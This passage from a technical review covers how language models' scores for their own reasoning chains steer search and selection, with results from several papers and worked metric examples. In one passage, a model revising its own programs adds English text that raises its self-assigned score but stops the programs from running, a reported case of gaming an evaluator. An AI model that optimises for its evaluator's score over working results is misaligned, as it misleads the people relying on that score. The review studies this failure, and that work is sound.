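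Suppose one chain always scores 0.6 and another is equally likely to score 0.3 or 0.8. The second has a lower average, 0.55, so an ordinary search that keeps only one chain would always drop it. The uncertainty-aware search would keep it half the time.

With one chain, this lowered coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%, because the search sometimes passed over the candidate with the best average score. With 16 chains, it raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, about the same as repeated sampling. The number of rounds that lost every correct chain fell most where correct chains were rare. Simply adding an uncertainty bonus to each score worked worse than ignoring uncertainty, because it favoured the most uncertain candidates even when their average scores were poor.

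Yu and colleagues found the method ineffective on the harder MATH problems because the value model was too weak. The method also can't help when the model is confident and wrong.

All these experiments used trained value models or process reward models as evaluators, rather than prompting the generator to judge itself. The value models started as copies of the generator and were then trained on its labelled solutions, 50 per problem for GSM8K. With self-evaluation, guided search may therefore fall behind at a different point or by a different amount. The reason for the loss still applies, because a branch is equally hard to recover whichever kind of evaluator discarded it.

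The uncertainty fix carries over less well. Scoring the same chain several times and treating the spread as the model's uncertainty would tend to miss shared errors. These errors barely vary between calls, so the spread would be small even where they make the scores unreliable.

### How a small error grows with length

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how errors in step scores accumulate. It starts from the true value function, which, when answers are either right or wrong, gives the generator's probability of reaching a correct answer from each point in the chain.

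Their aim is to sample from the model's correct chains in the proportions in which the model would naturally write them. Knowing the true values makes this simple. At each step, the search draws the next one with probability proportional to

model's probability of the step × value of the resulting state.

If two steps are equally likely and lead to states with values of 0.3 and 0.1, the search takes the first step 75% of the time. Choosing every step this way gives exactly the desired mix of correct chains. In practice the values are estimates, and two examples show how the method can then fail.

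In the first example, a chain is a string of H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and it is correct if it contains no c. The true value of a string with no c so far is (2/3) raised to the number of letters remaining. A correct chain is equally likely to have a or b at each position. Suppose the evaluator scores any string ending in a slightly too high, by a factor of 1 + ε. The search then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

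With ε = 0.1, that probability is 52.4% instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the search writes about 52 a's instead of 50, a shift of half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 instead of 5,000, a shift of nearly five standard deviations. The error at each step stays the same, but the shift in standard deviations grows with ε√H until the distribution of the search's outputs barely overlaps with that of correct chains.

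Every chain in this example is still correct, because the evaluator scores any string containing a c as zero. But the scoring errors skew the mix of correct chains. That matters to someone who wants varied test cases for a program, but not to someone who wants a single right answer.

The second example shows a loss of quality. Each step is 0 or 1, the model gives both equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The search should favour 1s while staying close to the model's probabilities, and the ideal balance here is to choose 1 about 73% of the time. But the evaluator's score after each step is the true value of the state before that step, so both options get the same score and the search chooses between them at random. On average, only 50% of its choices are 1s, however long the chain is.

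Delayed scores are plausibly a problem in reasoning too, since a bad step may look sound until the next one exposes its consequences. The late score doesn't help choose the current step, and a search that only moves forward can't use the information it contains about the previous one.

### A random walk that can step backwards

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy called VGB, an algorithm that treats the possible chains as a tree and moves through it at random. From any unfinished chain, it can add a step or erase the last one. The weight for erasing is the current chain's score. The weight for adding a particular step is the model's probability of that step multiplied by the score of the resulting chain.

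Suppose the current state scores 0.4 and has two equally likely next steps. If both resulting states also score 0.4, the forward weights add up to 0.4, and the walk goes back half the time. If both score only 0.1, the forward weights add up to 0.1, and it goes back 80% of the time. If both score 0.8, it goes back a third of the time. A low score that arrives late can therefore undo the step that caused it. (In the version they analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, which the mathematics requires but which doesn't change these proportions.)

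In the long run, the walk moves between any state and the one before it equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to

model's probability of writing the state × score of the state.

A finished chain connects only to the state just before it, so how often the walk visits that chain depends only on its probability and final score. If a sound checker gives correct chains 1 and wrong chains 0, the walk visits the correct ones in exactly the right proportions. Errors in the scores of unfinished chains affect how long the walk takes to settle into these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

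The main guarantee requires exact scores for finished chains and scores within a constant factor of the true value for all unfinished chains. Under these conditions, the number of moves needed in one run grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. A run may stop at an unfinished chain, so the number of moves needed to produce a finished one can grow with the cube of the length, though a known modification would reduce this to the square. By contrast, if whole chains are sampled until one is correct, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

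A second guarantee doesn't require an exact final score, and the other scores need to be accurate only on average over the beginnings of correct chains. This guarantee is weaker: most correct chains will not become much rarer than they should be. The walk may also produce wrong chains, so the user still needs a way to select among its outputs.

Because error is measured as a ratio, the score must be zero when the true value is zero, and only then. An evaluator that gives a dead end such as 10, 13, 13 any chance of success therefore breaks the condition for the main guarantee. If a model rates a solvable state "impossible" and the search converts that rating to zero, even a walk that can go backwards can't explore that branch.

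Measuring error as the difference between an evaluator's score and the true chance of success would be easier, but it isn't enough. Suppose exactly one string of 40 coin flips is correct. Even if the first 20 are right, the chance of finishing correctly is about one in a million. An evaluator that scores everything zero for the first 20 flips is never wrong by more than a millionth, yet it gives no guidance. An evaluator can therefore have a low average error on hard problems and still be useless for search.

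Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even with exact values if answers can earn partial credit. In their example, one opening guarantees a tiny reward, and the other usually earns nothing but occasionally earns the full reward. The first has the higher average, so the search discards the second unless its beam is extremely wide. This can't happen if answers are either right or wrong and the search evaluates every next step, because at least one step always leads to a state with a value as high as the current one. On such problems, failures come from errors in the scores or from good steps the generator never proposes.

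### What the backtracking experiments tested

Most of the experiments used small networks trained to estimate values from sampled completions. On the a-b-c task, VGB came closer to the correct mix than forward-only search did, and its advantage grew as the strings became longer.

VGB's clearest gain came on a task designed so that scores would reveal errors late. Each string had blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block revealed whether the earlier ones were acceptable. The networks learned to recognise a failed block well before they learned to predict one. At that stage of training, a forward-only search has about an even chance of getting each block right, so it would complete all eight blocks in about one attempt in 256. VGB could go back after a failed block, so it found correct strings in less time than the forward-only search, and its relative advantage grew with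 the number of blocks.

The gains were smaller with real language models. In one task, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, and a program checked that each one was valid. VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, but did about equally well on the types of object used and the number of distinct cases. In another task, the model had to write sentences without the letter e, and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent. The improvements generally required more computation.

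To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at the first finished chain, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results. None of the tasks involved a model judging its own reasoning. The results support the idea that going back can repair errors in step scores, but they don't show that it would solve more mathematics problems than using the same computation for extra chains. A search can also go back without moving at random, by saving the steps it sets aside and comparing them again later.

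### Search guided by the model's own scores

Two studies from 2026 had the generator score its own unfinished chains during search, using quite different methods. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) scored chains by perplexity, which falls as the average log-probability of the tokens rises. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic, keeping *k* chains (up to four) and trying *k* continuations of each. They then repeated the search with a trained process reward model as the evaluator.

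| Generator | Own perplexity: no search | Own perplexity: four chains kept | Trained evaluator: no search | Trained evaluator: four chains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Search guided by the model's own perplexity did not help, while the same search with a trained evaluator improved all three models. Llama and Mistral appeared to do worse with the perplexity-guided search, but this is less certain because the results varied widely across subjects and runs.

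In one biology question, the search chose a wrong path over the correct one because the wrong path scored 0.009 higher. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the biology selections that Dalal and colleagues examined for Mistral. They take such small margins as a sign that the choice was nearly random. But the scores are close partly because the perplexity calculation included the prompt and every earlier step, and competing chains often share most of that text.

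They also derive a limit on how many candidates a search should consider in each round:

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

Δ is how much better the correct candidate is than the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ. Small improvements in the evaluator can therefore justify a much wider search.

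The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct however many there are, so every extra candidate is a wrong one that might score well by chance. If the number of correct candidates grows with the pool, the same kind of noise need not reduce accuracy, as with best-of-N. The researchers also did not measure Δ and σ for their evaluators. The experiments therefore show that the quality of the evaluator matters, but they do not test the predicted limit.

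Written judgments gave better results in Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. Their models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, scored unfinished chains in random groups of four by how likely each was to reach a correct answer. The search paused after every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. If no chain finishes early, 128 chains become 96, then 72, 54 and 41. Pruning this lightly tolerates more scoring errors than keeping only one candidate in eight, as Yu and colleagues did.

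With GPT-OSS-20B, the method did about as well on the AIME mathematics competition as a search guided by token probabilities. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, its best accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's. One of the alternatives, a trained process reward model, was probably at a disadvantage on code because its training data was mathematical. Each method also used its own rule for choosing the final answer, so some of the difference may come from better selection rather than better pruning.

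A more direct test of the step scores started every search with 128 chains and varied only how many times the model scored each unfinished chain. Scoring each chain three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points across two models and three sets of problems. Random error in the model's judgments had therefore made the search lose correct answers. Even with repeated scoring, accuracy remained below the coverage of the original sampling.

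## How the damage is measured

Researchers usually measure an evaluator by collecting finished chains, labelling each one right or wrong by its final answer, and comparing the labels with the evaluator's scores. This takes little work because the same labelled set can be used for any number of evaluators. But researchers use several measures, and which of two evaluators is better can depend on the measure. Researchers can also run the whole search with evaluators of different quality and count how many problems it solves with each, but this takes more compute.

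### Measures on a fixed set of chains

In this invented example, a model writes four chains for an easy problem and four for a hard one, and evaluators A and B score all eight.

| Chain | Correct? | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Easy 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Easy 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Easy 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Hard 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
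| Hard 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Hard 3 | No | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Hard 4 | No | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Best-of-N returns a correct chain for both the easy and the hard problem when it uses B's scores, but only for the easy one when it uses A's. A still does better than B on most of the usual measures.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy within each problem | 5 of 6 pairs (83%) | 4 of 6 pairs (67%) |
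| AUROC over all eight chains | 14 of 16 pairs (88%) | 5 of 16 pairs (31%) |
| Right verdicts with a threshold of 0.5 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Average score of the chosen chains, against the share correct | 62.5% against 50% | 70% against 100% |
| Top-scored chain is correct | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Selection gap | 50 points | 0 points |

Ranking accuracy is how often a correct chain scores higher than a wrong chain for the same problem, across all such pairs. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the same measure over all pairs in the set, including those from different problems, with a tie counted as half a win. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the chosen chains. Coverage is 100% here because both problems have a correct chain.

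Despite its ranking accuracy of 83%, A does no better at best-of-N in this example than choosing at random, which would be right 75% of the time on the easy problem and 25% on the hard one, for an average of 50%. Ranking accuracy gives a mistake the same weight wherever it falls in the order, but best-of-N depends only on which chain scores highest. A scored one wrong chain above the only correct chain for the hard problem, so best-of-N chose a wrong chain. B scored a wrong chain above two correct ones for the easy problem, but best-of-N still chose a correct chain because a third one scored higher still.

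The accuracy of the top-scored chains means little without the accuracy of a random choice, which is the baseline, and the coverage, which is the upper limit. An evaluator that reaches 60% is only slightly better than a random choice that gives 58%, and falls far short of a coverage of 95%. If a random choice gives 20% and coverage is 62%, the same 60% is close to the best possible result.

Researchers should check calibration on the chosen chains alone as well as on all chains, because averaging over all chains can hide the optimizer's curse. A's scores average 0.75 on the easy problem, where three of the four chains are correct, and 0.25 on the hard one, where one of the four is correct, so the average score matches the accuracy on each problem. But the two chosen chains have an average score of 0.625, and only one of them is correct.

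Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, make this check on the best of 64 chains. They group the chosen answers by score and compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, where a correct chain counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For A's two chosen chains it is (0.15² + 0.40²)/2, or about 0.09. A low Brier score is easy to get on very hard problems, because a forecaster who always gives the success rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the chains are correct but only about 0.05 when one in twenty is.

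Kim and colleagues trained a verifier that processes the model's internal states for all the candidates together. On AIME, its Brier score was about half that of a trained verifier that processes one chain at a time, and its scores for the answers it chose were also better calibrated. These results don't apply to self-evaluation, but self-evaluation could be checked the same way.

The measures can also disagree on real data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three confidence signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement among repeated samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for a written confidence score and 0.19 for P(True). But the written score worked best for choosing which answers to accept. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all cutoffs, was 0.30 for the written score and 0.44 for agreement. With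 only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

An evaluator can raise its AUROC over a mixed set of problems by recognising which problems are easy. In the invented example, ten of the 16 pairs compare chains for different problems. A gets nine of those ten right and B gets one, which accounts for most of the difference between them. A search only chooses among chains for the same problem, so it never makes such comparisons.

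*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an extreme case. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. The evaluator scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0. AUROC is 0.9 for the 20 answers together but 0.5 for each question alone.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 when attempts were pooled and 0.75 within issues. Issues the agents solved more often also had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59. Pooling made only a modest difference there, but within-problem figures can be much lower. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that existing confidence signals often had a within-problem AUROC close to 0.5 on harder combinations of model and test, and reached about 0.7 only on some easier ones.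 The paper's proposed signal was typically around 0.7 and did best in 15 of 20 combinations.

Self-evaluation can do badly even on AUROC over a whole set of questions. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), three models answered questions about tables and then judged whether their answers were correct. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61. Gemini's was 0.51, but its written confidence scores reached 0.81, so the failure was partly due to how the researchers asked.

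Within-problem measures leave out any problem whose chains are all correct or all wrong, since it has no pairs of correct and wrong chains to compare. The result may then rest on a small part of the test set. It also depends on whether one averages over problems or counts all the pairs together. A problem with 32 correct chains out of 64 supplies 1,024 pairs, while one with a single correct chain supplies 63. Counting pairs therefore gives the first about 16 times the weight of the second, although repeated sampling is most useful on problems like the second.

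Ranking accuracy also doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the higher-scoring chain was more likely to be the correct one when its lead was larger. An evaluator with mediocre average accuracy may therefore still be worth following when one chain's score is much higher.

### Lenient evaluators, ties and missing verdicts

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, misleads when most chains are correct. If 90% of a model's chains are correct, an evaluator that accepts every chain is 90% accurate. An evaluator that accepts 85% of the correct chains and 15% of the wrong ones is only 85% accurate, but 98% of the chains it accepts are correct, compared with 90% for the first.

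*Circe* (2026), a paper on self-evaluation, reports the share of wrong responses accepted when the score threshold is loose enough to accept 95% of the correct ones. An evaluator that scores at random accepts 95% of the wrong ones too. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how the share of accepted responses that are correct changes as the threshold loosens. When most responses are correct, even random scores produce a large area, about 0.9 if 90% of responses are correct.

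Another common measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for correct chains with the F1 score for wrong ones. Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, tested six models as evaluators of SQL database queries. Five had exactly the same macro F1, 37.09%, almost certainly because each gave every query the same verdict. One of the five, CodeLlama-13B, also had the best ranking accuracy of the six, 58.4%. Its scores carried some information about which queries were better, but they all fell on the same side of the threshold for a "yes".

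The sixth model, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, shows how much ties can matter. Anjum first scored queries by the probability of the model's "true" or "false" verdict and then by the verdict alone. Ranking accuracy fell from 51.3% to 34.5%, although the top-scored query was correct slightly more often (57.5%, up from 56.5%). Ranking accuracy probably fell because bare verdicts produce many ties, which this measure counts as failures. A ranking accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator prefers wrong answers.

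Missing verdicts can also make a model's judgment look worse than it is. When Anjum limited the reasoning model to 256 tokens, more than 94% of its evaluations ended without a usable verdict, and ranking accuracy dropped below 2%. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,024 tokens. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a program could read the written confidence score for only three of 50 AIME problems. Researchers should report such failures separately, because a higher token limit or a better parser may fix them.

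### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these measures count a chain as correct if its final answer is correct, although a chain can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions step by step in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They call a right answer from faulty reasoning a "false positive", which is different from a wrong chain that an evaluator accepts.

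The checkers looked for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and could overlook slips that did not affect the answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered one AIME problem without showing any calculation. Another solution gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still reached the right answer. A missing step is arguably not a fault, since it could reflect a terse style, but it does make the chain impossible to check.

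Solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning were more common on harder test sets, and general-purpose models produced more of them than models trained for mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics produced them at a lower rate than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy measured by final answers stayed above accuracy measured by checked reasoning as more chains were sampled. This held for best-of-N, weighted voting and two kinds of tree search.

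Faulty reasoning inflates coverage more than it inflates best-of-N accuracy. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem with valid reasoning but reaches the right answer by luck in 2% of its chains. With 64 chains, its coverage on that problem is 73%. Best-of-N returns only one chain, so a few lucky chains affect its accuracy less. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME was large when they scored only final answers and noticeably smaller when they checked the reasoning. Part of a selection gap measured by final answers therefore comes from lucky chains rather than from the evaluator's errors.

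Labelling chains by their final answers also distorts the measured error rates. Suppose 30 of 100 chains have the right answer, but six of those rest on faulty reasoning. An evaluator that accepts only the 24 sound chains has made no mistakes, but its measured true-positive rate is 80%. A lenient evaluator that accepts all 30 would get 100%.

Having models check the reasoning would save a lot of work, but Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o all did poorly at finding the faulty solutions that people had identified. Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length, so the problem may be smaller or larger for current models.

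### Labels for unfinished chains

An unfinished chain has no final answer to compare with the answer key, so researchers must either read the chain themselves or wait until it is finished and check its answer.

In *RL of Thoughts* (2025), Hao, Li and colleagues read 100 samples of a language model's unfinished reasoning and judged the model's evaluation of that reasoning to be accurate in 82. The model rates its own progress on seven points, such as whether it has set up the problem correctly and whether its calculations are right. A small trained network then uses the ratings to choose what the model does next, such as reasoning one more step or revising the last one.

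An evaluator that judged 82 of 100 sampled steps correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 73% to 88%. A bigger limitation is that this figure combines two error rates. If 80 of the steps were sound, an evaluator that approved everything would have been right 80 times. An audit is far more informative if it reports separately how often the evaluator approved sound steps and how often it approved faulty ones.

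Planting errors in a chain reduces the reading, because the experimenter already knows where they are. Hao and colleagues tried this with a GSM8K problem about a garden with ten yellow flowers and 80% more purple ones. One version of the chain gave the number of purple flowers as 10 × 0.8 = 8, and another gave it as 10 × 1.8 = 17. The model correctly identified the first as an error in setting up the problem and the second as a calculation error. But this was a single problem, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model makes itself. In another of their examples, the model derived a wrong equation and then rated it correct, so the system compared plans when it should have revised the step.

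Instead of reading an unfinished chain, researchers can let the model finish it several times and count the correct answers. This scales well, but the labels are noisy. Suppose one unfinished chain has a 50% chance of ending correctly and another has 30%. With eight continuations of each, the worse chain will do at least as well as the better one 28% of the time. An evaluator that correctly preferred the better chain would then seem wrong, because the labels would show the two chains as tied or in the opposite order. More continuations reduce this noise.

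### Changing the evaluator and keeping the search

Measurements on a fixed set of chains cannot show how errors add up during a search. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures this directly by varying only the accuracy of the evaluator and keeping the generator and the search the same.

The generator was CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for code. It turned questions from two test sets, Spider and Bird, into SQL queries and wrote short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. Chen and colleagues compared three procedures. The first, which they call re-ranking, was best-of-N with five programs. The second revised a program for up to ten rounds, guided by the evaluator's scores. The third was a tree search that built each program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time.

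To score a possible next step, the tree search had the generator complete the program from that point. The evaluator scored the completed versions, and the step received the highest score. In preliminary trials without these completions, language models struggled to score the partial programs.

To control the simulated evaluator's accuracy, Chen and colleagues started with scores based on the correct answer. A GSM8K program scored 1 if its answer was right and 0 otherwise. A SQL query scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the first five rows of its result matched the correct rows. The evaluator returned this true score, s, with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

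On GSM8K, this makes the true-positive rate τ and the false-positive rate 1 − τ. A correct program outscores a wrong one with probability τ² and ties with it with probability 2τ(1 − τ). If ties count as half a win, ranking accuracy is exactly τ. At τ = 0.9, it is 0.81 plus half of 0.18, or 0.9. On SQL, ranking accuracy follows τ less closely because inverting a score near the middle changes it little. A half-right query's score of 0.43, for instance, becomes 0.57.

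The accuracy of best-of-N rose linearly with τ. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when τ was 0.8 or less, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Repeated revision was usually no better than best-of-N until the evaluator was perfect. On the SQL tasks, all the methods needed an evaluator accuracy of about 80% to beat a single program written with greedy decoding.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the simulated evaluator with real models. Only CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs. It ranked a correct program above a wrong one in 62.2% of pairs on GSM8K, 58.2% on Spider and 49.4% on Bird, where it did no better than chance. The table compares searches that used its scores with searches that used perfect scores.

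| Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy program, no evaluator | 62.3% | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Self-evaluation, best-of-N | 57.5% | 13.3% | 39.7% |
| Self-evaluation, tree search | 55.5% | 13.3% | 41.0% |
| Perfect scores, best-of-N | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Perfect scores, tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% |

On both SQL sets, generating several programs and letting the model choose one was worse than generating only one. The rows with perfect scores show that better choices were available. Tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems because it was slow, and its advantage over best-of-N there could be due to chance, even with perfect scores.

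Tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because it had to complete programs to score single steps. With self-evaluation on Bird, it averaged 296 seconds per problem, compared with 17 for best-of-N.

Chen and colleagues also examined the problems that best-of-N solved and the more elaborate methods did not, with the strongest evaluators they had used in the search. On every test set, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one in at least half of these failures. In the rest, the search had stopped before it found a correct program. On Spider, repeated revision failed on 37 problems that best-of-N solved. In 15 of them, it had written the correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. A better evaluator could have prevented those 15 failures, but it can't help when the search never writes a correct program.

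### Random errors and real ones

Inverting scores at random makes accuracy easy to control, but real evaluators don't make their mistakes at random. The simulation can therefore overstate or understate the harm a real evaluator of the same accuracy would do, depending on how its mistakes are distributed.

Random inversion can overstate the harm when real errors cluster on a few problems, as they can when a search prunes unfinished chains. If 30% of a model's chains for each problem are correct, inverting 10% of scores at random (τ = 0.9) limits best-of-N's precision to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. An evaluator that inverts every score on one problem in ten and none on the others also gets 90% of its scores right, but with many chains best-of-N succeeds on 90% of problems.

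The GSM8K simulation can understate the harm when an evaluator tends to miss particular mistakes. In the simulation, a wrong program outscores all the correct ones only if the evaluator inverts its score and all of theirs, which becomes less likely the more correct programs there are. A real evaluator can give its highest score to a wrong chain however many correct ones there are, especially if it shares the error that produced the chain. The simulation also inverts scores at random, independently for each program, so if five programs contain the same mistake, the simulated evaluator will probably catch it in most of them, while a real one may miss it in all five.

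A real evaluator's errors, unlike random ones, can follow a pattern, so a search can also drift towards whatever the evaluator overrates. When CodeLlama-13B revised its own GSM8K programs and scored the revisions, accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single program generated by greedy decoding. The model had copied the program and added explanations in ordinary English, which shared words with the problem and tended to raise the score but stopped the program from running.

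Chen and colleagues' results suggest that their simulation was too optimistic about tree search. When GPT-3.5 was shown each program's output, its ranking accuracy on a fixed set of programs reached 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird, about the level at which tree search began to win in the simulation. Yet with these evaluations, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider problems and best-of-N solved 67.0%. On Bird the figures were 22.7% and 22.3%. Real errors may do more harm than random ones at the same accuracy, or GPT-3.5 may have been less accurate on the programs that tree search produced than on the fixed set.

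### Later tests

The 90% threshold and the 10- to 20-fold slowdown come from one generator, which newer models have long since surpassed, and a tree search that completed whole programs to score each step. Later papers present both figures as general facts about tree search, but later experiments have repeated only parts of the design.

Anjum reused the Spider problems and the best-of-N procedure, without tree search, to compare the small reasoning model with older evaluators. When the reasoning model chose the final queries, 56.0% were correct, compared with 54.0% for CodeLlama-13B, a model more than eight times its size. Anjum concludes that reasoning models make better evaluators, but the difference is only eight queries out of 400, and on the fixed set CodeLlama-13B had been better both at ranking pairs and at putting a correct query on top. When a program first removed the queries that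 would not run, both evaluators reached 58.3%. The reasoning model judged queries written by another model, since it could write a correct one itself only 7.2% of the time.

Hao and colleagues came closer to testing self-evaluation by adding noise to the ratings that Qwen2.5-7B gave its own unfinished reasoning. The figures are accuracies.

| Ratings used | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
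| The model's own | 92.9% | 44.6% | 79.0% | 72.2% |
| 30% noise | 92.3% | 43.8% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| 50% noise | 91.7% | 34.8% | 68.4% | 65.0% |
| Random ratings | 89.8% | 28.1% | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| No ratings, direct answer | 91.6% | 31.3% | 68.9% | 63.9% |

With random ratings, the system did worse than the model answering directly, so the self-evaluations were improving its accuracy. At 30% noise, accuracy fell by less than a point on GSM8K and on GPQA, but by almost eight points on StrategyQA. The 50% result is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues say they flipped half of the yes-or-no ratings, which should leave almost no information if the flips were random, yet accuracy was still four points higher than with random ratings. Their noise also has the same limitation as the inverted scores, because it isn't concentrated on the mistakes that the model tends to miss.

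The nearest equivalent with current reasoning models is the work of Buvanesh and colleagues, who scored unfinished chains repeatedly, but their gain of 2 to 6 points reflects only the harm from random error. Measuring the harm from biases and shared errors requires running the same search with an evaluator that doesn't have them, such as a sound checker.

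## Whether judging a chain is easier than producing one

The case for self-evaluation rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model that solves a problem only occasionally might still recognise a correct solution, and could then improve by writing many chains and keeping the one it recognises. The argument has four premises:

1. Many problems take less computation to check than to solve.
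2. Language models share this advantage, so they check better than they solve.
3. A model's judgments therefore add information to its own samples.
4. That information is enough to choose well.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. For example, a model might be good at checking sudoku grids and still accept so many wrong ones that it chooses poorly.

### Which problems are easier to check

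Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. No known method solves every large case quickly, but a program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

This advantage depends on having something to check. A finished colouring shows that three colours are enough for a network. A claim that three colours are not enough comes with no colouring to check, so testing it may mean searching through the possible ones. Unfinished chains have the same problem, because judging whether one can still succeed may mean looking for a solution. The argument therefore supports choosing among finished chains much better than it supports pruning unfinished ones.

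*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on models that write and grade competition proofs, also argues that the relative ease of checking a proof justifies trusting a grader only on whether the proof is correct. A grader that finds a gap may not know how to solve the problem. In that case it can't tell whether the gap is easy to fix, so its score for a flawed proof is a poor measure of progress.

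### GPT-4 as a checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check every answer. These included the Game of 24, graph colouring and Blocksworld, where the model plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but uses unrelated names for the actions and properties, such as "succumb" for a move.

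GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound checker that reported the first error in each wrong answer. In another version, GPT-4 got no feedback and started afresh each time, until the checker accepted an answer or it had made 25 attempts.

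| Task | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Solved: one attempt | Solved: self-critique | Solved: checker with feedback | Solved: checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

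Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, though on the Game of 24 the loss was only two puzzles in 100. The sound checker raised accuracy on all four. On most tasks, GPT-4 did at least as well with fresh attempts as with feedback. But feedback helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the checker identified the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

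GPT-4 failed for different reasons on different tasks. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was not evidence that a colouring was correct. The check required only comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, but GPT-4's criticisms cited many links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, its verdicts were informative, but it solved too few puzzles for them to be enough. If 5 of 100 proposals are correct, an evaluator with GPT-4's error rates on this game accepts about four of them along with ten wrong ones. The graph-colouring result counts against the premise that models find checking easy when the task is easy to check, while the Game of 24 result counts mainly against the premise that their judgments are accurate enough for choosing between proposals.

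Stechly and colleagues object that computational complexity is irrelevant to a language model to the extent that the model does "approximate retrieval", reproducing patterns from its training text. Complexity measures how many steps an algorithm needs. If a model doesn't run the algorithm, checking will be easier for it than solving only where its training text has prepared it better for checking.

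Mystery Blocksworld supports this objection. Renaming the actions doesn't change the computation needed to check a plan, yet the share of correct plans that GPT-4 rejected rose from 15% to 97%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not reliably carrying out the check, but it does not show that a language model can't.

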